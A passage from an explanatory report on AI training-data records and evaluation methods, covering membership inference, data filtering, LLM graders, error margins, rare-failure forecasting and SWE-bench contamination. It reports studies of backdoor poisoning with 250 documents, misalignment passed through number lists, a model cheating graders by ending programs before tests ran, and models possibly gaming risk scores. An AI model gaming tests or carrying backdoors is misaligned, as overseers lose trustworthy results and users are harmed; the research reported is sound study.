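A publisher that suspects a developer of using its articles may have only the model to go on. Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Most methods rely on the fact that a model tends to predict text it has trained on a little better than text it hasn't. For a text x of n tokens, a tester can calculate the model's average "surprise", or loss:

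L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to each token based on the tokens before it. If the loss L(x) is below some threshold, the tester guesses that x was in the training data. But almost any model gives a cliché a low loss, so better methods compare the loss with that of a reference model that wasn't trained on the text.

Researchers often score methods for detecting training texts by how often they rate a random training text as more likely to have been in the training data than a random outside text. Guessing scores 50%. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters and a known training set. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. Large models are typically trained on each text only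 about once, among a vast number of others, so a single text has little effect on the model. Duan and colleagues also point out that outside texts often share long phrases with the training data, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

Some of the more impressive results came from faulty comparisons. Testers used older articles as training texts and articles about recent events as outside texts. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that simple methods, such as looking for dates, could outperform the published attacks without consulting the model. The attacks may have been detecting when a text was written rather than whether it was in the training data.

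Stronger attacks exist but are expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models, with up to a billion parameters, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their attack beat guessing but stayed below 70% in practical settings. A publisher couldn't afford to train comparable reference models for a leading commercial system, and even 70% would be weak evidence that the system was trained on any single article.

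Getting a model to reproduce a long passage word for word is much better evidence that it was trained on that passage. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. But it had not memorised most of the books they tried, and failure to extract a book doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data.

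*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a publisher generate 1,000 random strings, put one chosen at random on its website, and keep the rest private. If a later model predicts the published string better than all the others, the chance of this happening by luck is one in 1,000. That gives a court or regulator a known error rate, which ordinary membership inference can't provide without a trustworthy set of texts that weren't in the training data.

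When the training data is public, people can search it. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps those made up of unusual words, retrieves documents that contain them and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. The tool searches about 4.6 trillion tokens and returns results within seconds.

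A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer, since the model might have learned the same thing from other pages. The tool also misses paraphrases and translations. Researchers can estimate a training example's effect with influence functions, which approximate how an output would change if that example had counted slightly more in training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied these to models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The method requires the model's weights, its training data and a lot of computing power.

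### Can a few documents change behaviour?

Data poisoning means adding material to a training set to change what the model does. The attacker may want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger training sets harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more data, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They chose a fairly harmless backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish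 in response to a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training tokens. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

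The result may not extend to the largest current models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters and train on far more data. Making a model write subtly insecure code might also take more documents than making it produce gibberish. An attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training might weaken the backdoor. But developers can no longer rely on a large training set to dilute a small amount of malicious text.

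Auditors can't rely on spot checks either. If 250 documents in a training set of 500 million are poisoned, an auditor who reads 10,000 chosen at random has about a 0.5% chance of reading even one of them. Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor too, because testers don't know the trigger.

Good records are more useful once somebody suspects a problem. If a source turns out to have been compromised, the developer can use the log to identify which dataset versions included it and which models trained on them. The developer should record a hash of the content as well as the web address, since the page may have changed.

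### Does removing data remove an ability?

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered pretraining data to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, then ran a trained classifier on many of them. This added less than 1% to the computation required. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, so they could attribute differences between the models to the filter.

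The filtered models did little better than chance on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The models' lack of this knowledge also persisted through further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. This resistance to retraining matters most for models with published weights, which anyone can retrain.

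The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Giving such a model a search tool might therefore restore much of what the developer had removed, so an assessor should test the model with its tools.

Filtering would probably do less to limit hacking. The biology questions depended on specialised facts, which a developer can remove from the training data, but hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which a developer has to keep if it wants to sell a strong coding model.

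Removing bad material from training data can also make a model's behavior harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models on mixtures of ordinary web text and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models that had seen some toxic text formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress later. A developer could therefore truthfully report training on toxic text and still have a less toxic product than one who had removed it.

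### Can harmless-looking data carry unwanted traits?

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up traits with no visible connection to its training text.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers and simple punctuation, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, chose owls about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

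The researchers then repeated the experiment with a teacher they had made misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code. This teacher sometimes endorsed violence or other harm in reply to harmless questions. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. Teachers also passed on traits through computer code and written reasoning.

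The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' proof helps explain why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step Δ towards some trait. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on an input x. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on x change as each weight changes. The difference between the two models' outputs is then approximately JΔ. If the student minimises the squared difference, its own step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between the two steps is

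Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or does not move along it. This holds for any x, including lists of numbers. Models with different starting weights have different matrices, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Real training involves many larger steps, so the proof shows how the effect can arise but does not predict its strength.

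Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, often suppressed the effect. The experiments also used teachers deliberately given a strong trait and students trained on a narrow range of their outputs. The results therefore don't show that every model trained on AI-generated text inherits its teacher's faults. But developers can't rule out inherited faults just by reading the text or filtering it for bad content. They also need to know which model wrote the text, how that model behaves, and whether it shares a starting point with the student.

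### Synthetic data and reinforcement-learning tasks

Disclosure rules designed for data from websites and books are poorly suited to this kind of training. Under the European Commission's template, a developer names the models that generated its synthetic data if they are on the market. For unreleased models, it provides information about them, including a general description of their training data where this is known and relevant to people's rights. The template has no field for the teacher's test results, or for whether the teacher and student share a base model. Data that an AI model has cleaned or annotated doesn't count as synthetic. Under AB 2013, a developer need only say whether it used synthetic data.

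Reinforcement learning raises a different problem because the model generates much of the text it learns from during training. For example, a developer might give a model thousands of broken programs to repair and reward every repair that passes an automatic test. A list of domains or a token count would reveal very little about this process. The EU template puts feedback from AI models under synthetic data and human-generated data under other sources, but it has no place to describe the tasks or the grader, which is the program or model that assigns the rewards.

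The grader can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. One way it cheated was to end the program before all the tests had run, which the grader counted as a success. This fault was in the grader, so an assessor could have read every broken program and still missed it.

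A useful record would include the tasks, the grader's code, any instructions to human or AI judges, the exploits the developer found, and when it fixed them. Ojewale and colleagues partly cover this by calling for records of human feedback and of the reward models that developers train on it. A developer could publicly describe the main types of task and grader without publishing the tasks themselves, which would lose some of their value if rivals could copy them.

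### What a data record can show about behaviour

A trustworthy record of the training data can make some tests unnecessary. If it shows that the data included no customer conversations, the model can't have learned a patient's private information directly from those conversations, though it could still have done so through synthetic data from another model. Testers can also use the record to decide what to test. A model trained heavily on one company's medical records needs checking for leaks of those records, and one trained on little Polish text needs testing in Polish before a Polish clinic relies on it.

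Predicting behaviour from the record is much harder. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. If a model becomes more flattering after a data update, the update is an obvious possible cause, but the developer may have changed the reward rules in the same week. The clearest test is to train two models that differ only in their data, but few developers would do this at full scale to answer one question. They do run such comparisons on small models when deciding what data to use, and those results belong in the record, including the ones that weren't useful.

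### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information confidential. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it had spent about $4 million of the estimated $10 million cost of its Granite 3 8B model on data processing. A rival that obtained the exact mixture and filters could avoid much of that expense. A detailed list of sources might also help an attacker decide where to plant poisoned documents.

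Trade secrecy is a weaker argument against naming websites and crawlers, because rivals can crawl the same public web and the valuable knowledge is mostly in how a developer selects and weights what it finds. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers may also stay silent because disclosure could help copyright holders who are suing. The public has no reason to protect that strategy, though it may be legally sensible.

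The European Commission justifies the light disclosure rules for licensed data by arguing that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements and so already know about them. That is true of a newspaper that has licensed its archive, but a clinic that wants to know whether a model was trained on current medical textbooks doesn't have this information. Naming the source would help the clinic and would seldom reveal how the developer used the data, so developers should have to publish source names unless they can show that doing so would cause a specific harm.

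Privacy limits how much anyone can publish, especially of the data itself. The clinic's vendor can't post 5,000 patients' notes online. Even a search tool like OLMoTrace could let someone enter a patient's name and learn that the person had been treated at the clinic. The vendor can still publish the number and type of notes, the dates they cover, the legal basis for using them and the method for removing names.

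Hashes partly address both problems. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a developer publish signed references to entries in its private log, together with hashes and a few non-sensitive facts. An auditor with access to the log could later confirm that the developer hadn't changed those entries. The hash of a large dataset reveals practically nothing about its contents, but hashing a single short record is riskier, because someone who guesses the record correctly can calculate the same hash and confirm the guess.

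Everyone else would still have to trust the auditor. For most outsiders, that is reasonable for the exact mixture of data and the text of private records, as long as the auditor is independent and gets to see them. Trusting an auditor is not enough for the names of crawlers, because website owners need those names to block them.

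## Designing a test and reading its score

A record of the training data can help testers decide what to look for, but the clinic still has to test its summariser to find out how often it omits an allergy. The claim was that at least 99% of its summaries of outpatient notes include every allergy. To test that, someone has to define what counts as including an allergy, choose the notes, set the test conditions, mark the summaries, repeat the runs and work out how far off the score could be. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a precise score that is poor evidence for or against the claim.

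### Defining the quality

If a note records that a patient collapsed after taking amoxicillin, and the summary mentions a "penicillin allergy", testers need a rule for whether that counts as an error. They should write the rule before they see any results, so that they can't adjust it to suit the product. The usual mistake at this step is to name the test after a broad quality but measure a narrower one. This tends to show when someone reads the wrong answers and finds that many have little to do with the named quality. For example, a model may have known the answer but lost the mark for a misplaced bracket.

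In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for this and other threats to construct validity in published benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. The experts recorded how each paper defined the quality it meant to measure, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas.

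About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were open to dispute, as with "harmlessness". About 61% measured a quality made up of several abilities, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each ability separately. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its makers present as a test of informal reasoning. A model can fail a problem by misreading a sentence or making an arithmetic mistake, so a high score is good evidence of ability in school mathematics but weaker evidence of reasoning in general. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed.

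The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. When two experts examined the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the percentages are approximate.

### Choosing tasks from the intended use

Testers often use whatever tasks are readily available. At least 27% of the benchmarks in the review did so for some of their material, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Testers can detect the resulting error by checking whether the score drops on new tasks drawn from the model's actual use. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model calculates with harder numbers.

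The clinic could draw notes at random from the past year, but many of them may not mention an allergy. If only one in five does, a sample of 500 will have about 400 notes with no allergy to omit, and a summariser that misses an allergy in 5% of the remaining notes will still score 99%. Testers should report the result for notes that mention an allergy separately. They should also leave out the 5,000 notes used for fine-tuning, because the model may have partly memorised them.

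### Fixing the conditions

A common error is to test a model with one set of instructions, tools and settings and apply the result to a different set-up. The error becomes apparent when a second team can't reproduce the score. To test the clinic's claim, testers should copy the vendor's set-up exactly. To test a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, they should give the model the best tools and instructions a determined user could provide.

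The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, matters a great deal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) varied it on questions that are easy for people. On the paper's strictest measure, Claude Opus 5.5 beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 61.1% to 35.3% at low effort, but Sonnet led by 67.6% to 63.0% at the highest effort. A comparison that didn't state the effort level could therefore have favored either model.

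To get steadier scores, testers sometimes lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. He imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 33% to 100%, for an average of 67%. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so its score rises to 75% without any improvement in its knowledge.

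### Grading by another model

Software can grade answers that must match a fixed answer, and about 81% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used exact matching for at least some items. Grading summaries takes judgement. Clinicians can do it, but they are expensive, so testers often use another language model instead. The most common mistake is then to report that model's score as if it were the true score.

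Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to estimate the error and correct for it. Let θ be the true share of correct answers. The grader's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it marks correct, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. On average, the grader will report a score of

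p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

which rearranges to

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a model that is right 50% of the time will score about 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time will score about 84%. These scores overstate the weaker model's accuracy, understate the stronger one's and shrink the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

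Testers estimate the two rates by having people mark a sample of the same answers. In Lee and colleagues' example with the grader just described and a raw score of 30%, about 200 human-marked answers narrow the 95% range for the true score to ten points.

A model grader's score can still need the correction when the grader agrees with people on most answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, reports that a model grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The grader rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. As a result, it scored GPT-4o at 62.1%, while people scored it at 72.0%. Putting the grader's score, its sensitivity (85%) and its specificity (about 97%) into the formula recovers the 72%.

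Graders can also be too lenient. On Brazilian university entrance questions, *BLUEX v2* (2026) found that its grader was slightly lenient. The grader agreed with two reviewers 87% and 89.5% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. On software specifications, *SLR-Eval* (2026) found that a model grader agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, just under 90% of the time.

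A grader's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' scores but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers' scores. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random carelessness doesn't explain the difference. A vendor that says its grader "agrees with humans" should therefore say who those humans were, for example whether they were doctors.

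If people are available to mark answers, testers could also skip the model grader and use the human marks directly. By Lee and colleagues' formula, when the true score is 50%, a grader that recognises right and wrong answers equally well must be correct about 85% of the time to give a more precise result than the same human marks alone. This requirement rises to about 93% when the true score is 90%. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, met the requirement, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

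A grader can also make different errors on different models' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one correction to every model without checking for such differences, because even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead in a close comparison.

Rare failures are especially hard to measure with a model grader. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clinic summaries omit an allergy, and the grader catches nine of them but also rejects 2% of the good summaries. It will flag about 29 summaries, giving a score of 97.1%, which would lead the clinic to wrongly reject the 99% claim. The clinic would do better to use the grader as a filter, with a clinician reading every flagged summary and a random sample of the rest.

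### Faults in the testing software

A good grader can't make up for faults in the software around it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a type of check on construct validity in which testers edit a benchmark's questions. Rewording a question shouldn't change the score, but reversing its meaning usually should. The researchers ran these checks on five safety benchmarks with two small open models and recorded the faults in their own software.

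| Fault | What happened | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An edit never reaches the model | The scoring code ignored a change to the answer labels on two benchmarks | The model seems unaffected by labels |
| The software misreads answers | It recognised only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong | The model seems less truthful than it is |
| The scoring departs from the benchmark's method | On a test of stereotypes, the code treated the stereotyped sentence as correct | A score of 99% looks like fairness but means the opposite |
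| The error calculation separates linked items | The code sampled original and edited questions independently | The margin of error is unreliable |
| One measure serves opposite kinds of test | A fair model should not change its answer when a question names a different social group, but the measure rewarded change | A fair model makes the benchmark look broken |

Li and colleagues introduced another scoring fault while repairing the software. The new code looked for two answer words among the 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and assigned a default label instead. The results still looked plausible, so they noticed the fault only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

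None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark in the study passed all six of its proposed audit checks, and none could have, because two of the checks were not yet in place. This is a single case study with 200 questions per benchmark, so it shows that these faults happen but not how often. The study mainly recommends that auditors publish a log of every fault they find, including how it changed the numbers. Testers can also catch some faults easily by feeding the scoring software a set of perfect answers and a set of wrong ones before they test any model.

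### Best performance and dependable performance

A model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Testers who ask each question once may miss this, and those who ask it several times and report only the best answer will make the model look more reliable than it is.

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed Humanity's First Exam to measure consistency. One of its 544 questions asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people solved the original.

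They ran each of 18 models six times on every question. If a model was right on c of the six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from them would all be right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. One failure in six runs reduces this to 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the values for a family's four questions gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% on this stricter measure.

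| Model | At least one of 16 runs correct | Single try | All 16 runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 100% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Success on at least one of the 16 runs measures a model's best performance, while success on all 16 runs measures its dependable performance. Best performance matters most when testing for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can try many times and keep the one answer that works. The clinic needs dependable performance because its doctors will usually see only one summary of each note.

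Random errors explain only part of the drop. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly across the questions, a model with its single-try score of 97.8% would have scored about 70% on the strict measure (0.978¹⁶). It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it almost always failed. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs. A product could reduce occasional errors by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, but that wouldn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

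Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the results don't estimate failure rates in everyday use. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam is a poor guide to how well a model summarises text. People answered the original questions correctly on 90.8% of single tries, a lower score than the best models achieved, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether people answer consistently. They checked the model grader's work only on answers it had marked wrong, so they could have missed wrong answers that it had marked right.

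The clinic could use this method by running the summariser several times on each note, reordering the note's paragraphs, and counting the notes for which every summary includes every allergy.

### Margins of error

A score from a sample of tasks will differ somewhat from the score on all the tasks the sample represents. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Without them, people may treat a difference of a point or two as real even though it could disappear with a new set of questions.

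For a score s on n independent items, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a score of 90% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.34 points, and the margin is about 2.6 points. The true rate plausibly lies between 87.4% and 92.6%. The margin covers only luck in drawing the items, and does nothing to correct for a biased grader or the wrong kind of notes.

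The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the 500 notes came from 50 patients with ten notes each, and the summariser either handled all of a patient's notes correctly or failed on all of them, the clinic would effectively have only 50 observations, and the margin would be 8.3 points. Real clusters are rarely that extreme, but Miller found that allowing for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

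Repeated runs of the same item form a cluster too, so six runs on each of 500 notes are not 3,000 independent observations. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each item first. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, he calculates that running each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and that unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds. After a few runs per note, adding new notes is more useful than adding runs.

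When testers compare two models, they should give both the same items and analyse the difference on each one. Suppose the clinic's current model gets 88% on 500 independent notes and a new one gets 90%. If the testers treat the scores as coming from separate samples, the margin on the two-point difference is 3.9 points, so the new model might well be worse. But suppose the models disagreed on only 20 notes, with the new one right on 15 and the old one on five. The paired calculation uses the variance of the differences:

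SE = √((20/500 − 0.02²) / 500) ≈ 0.9 points

The margin falls to about 1.7 points, so the improvement now looks real, though small. The extra precision required no further testing, because the two models tended to do well or badly on the same notes.

Evaluators can calculate beforehand how many questions they need. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 independent questions.

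### When a test finds no failures

The usual formula breaks down when a model makes no mistakes. It gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If the true rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

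r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a true failure rate of about 0.3% is still plausible. For a service with ten million uses a day, that would mean 30,000 failures daily.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | about 3,000 |
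| 1,000,000 | about 0.0003% | about 30 |

The clinic could support its 99% claim with about 300 independent notes if the summariser made no omissions, or about 470 if it made one. To claim that its agent deletes files outside the project folder in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, the software company would need about 30,000 tasks without such a deletion. That may be feasible with automatic checking. Direct testing is impossible in practice for a failure that must not happen even once in a billion uses.

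### Forecasting rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn more from tests in which nothing has gone wrong. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying on another run. The paper defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If ten million requests each have a one-in-ten-million chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that it appears at least once.

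The method estimates how dangerous the worst request in a large deployment will be:

1. Testers estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request, either by sampling many responses or by reading off the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful response.
2. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. They take the ten highest scores and estimate S, the share of requests that score above each one. In the extreme tail, log S should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they fit log S = aψ + b.
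4. They extend the line to the score that only one request in n would exceed, ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, and convert it back to a probability.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this mainly on Claude models from 2024, with automatically generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across a wider range of test and deployment sizes. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a separate test, they forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of five percentage points.

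Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten could still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand. The method assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test requests come from the same mix as those in real use. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, and they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's responses. In most experiments, they tracked the probability of one specific harmful response, although a model could give the same information in many different words.

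Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasts can be badly wrong on real requests. They used toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots, and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One possible cause is a rare kind of request that is missing from the test but turns up in a large deployment. If one request in 10,000 uses an unusual trick, a test with 1,000 requests will probably contain no such request, and the line will describe only requests without the trick. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecast risk on unseen requests, but took them from the same pool of paraphrases as its test requests, so it didn't test for this problem.

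Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and about 60. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking a secret later in its reply, so they recommend checking the result with measurements that were not used in training.

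A developer has good reason to delay a release if the forecast is bad. A reassuring forecast deserves less weight, because a test that lacks the most dangerous kind of request tends to make the risk look too low.

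## Keeping tests informative as models improve

Even a well-designed test can stop being informative, as the language benchmark GLUE did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Tests can also become less informative in ways that are harder to spot, because scores may keep rising and still look meaningful.

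### How a benchmark wears out

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model score well from memory. A developer can look for it by searching the training data for long runs of words from the test. Outsiders usually can't do that, but they can give the model part of a question and see whether it supplies the rest word for word. They can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. Some test makers put a "canary string", a unique run of characters, in their files so that developers can filter them out, and a model that recites the string has probably seen such a file. None of these checks can rule out contamination, because a model may have learned from a question that it can't recite.

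Saturation is easier to detect. If two models score 97% and 98% on 500 questions, the margins of error are about 1.5 and 1.2 points, so testers can't tell which model is better. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, questions of similar difficulty separate models well but only over a narrow range of ability, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range less precisely. Saturation mostly harms rankings, so the clinic can still use a test that every product passes to check whether its summariser includes every allergy at least 99% of the time.

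Faulty questions matter more as scores rise. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of a test's questions, those questions account for few of the errors of a model that scores 50%, but they could account for half the errors of one that scores 96%. Testers can ask experts to review the questions that strong models keep failing, but this won't catch questions whose marking accepts wrong answers.

Selective reporting happens when a developer tries many versions or settings and publishes only the flattering results. Outsiders can run the model themselves and check whether the developer has stopped reporting any tests in its announcements.

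### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Each problem is a reported fault that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. To succeed, the change must pass tests that the model never sees and that the old code failed, without breaking anything that worked before.

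Many of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that scores rose quickly at first but then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the test.

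It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
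- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. In one case the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were deliberately hard. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of those can be solved fairly, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already close to that.

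OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that wasn't explicitly specified in the problem description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models on every problem, for up to 15 turns each. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. In one case, Gemini did so from the problem's ID alone.

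GPT-5 had access to the answers when it generated the questions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. The exercise is good evidence that the models had been exposed to some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

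As a stopgap, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But a model can also find answers during a test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original test software gave the model a project's full history, which could include the fix. The Center hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the projects.

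### What FrontierCode measures instead

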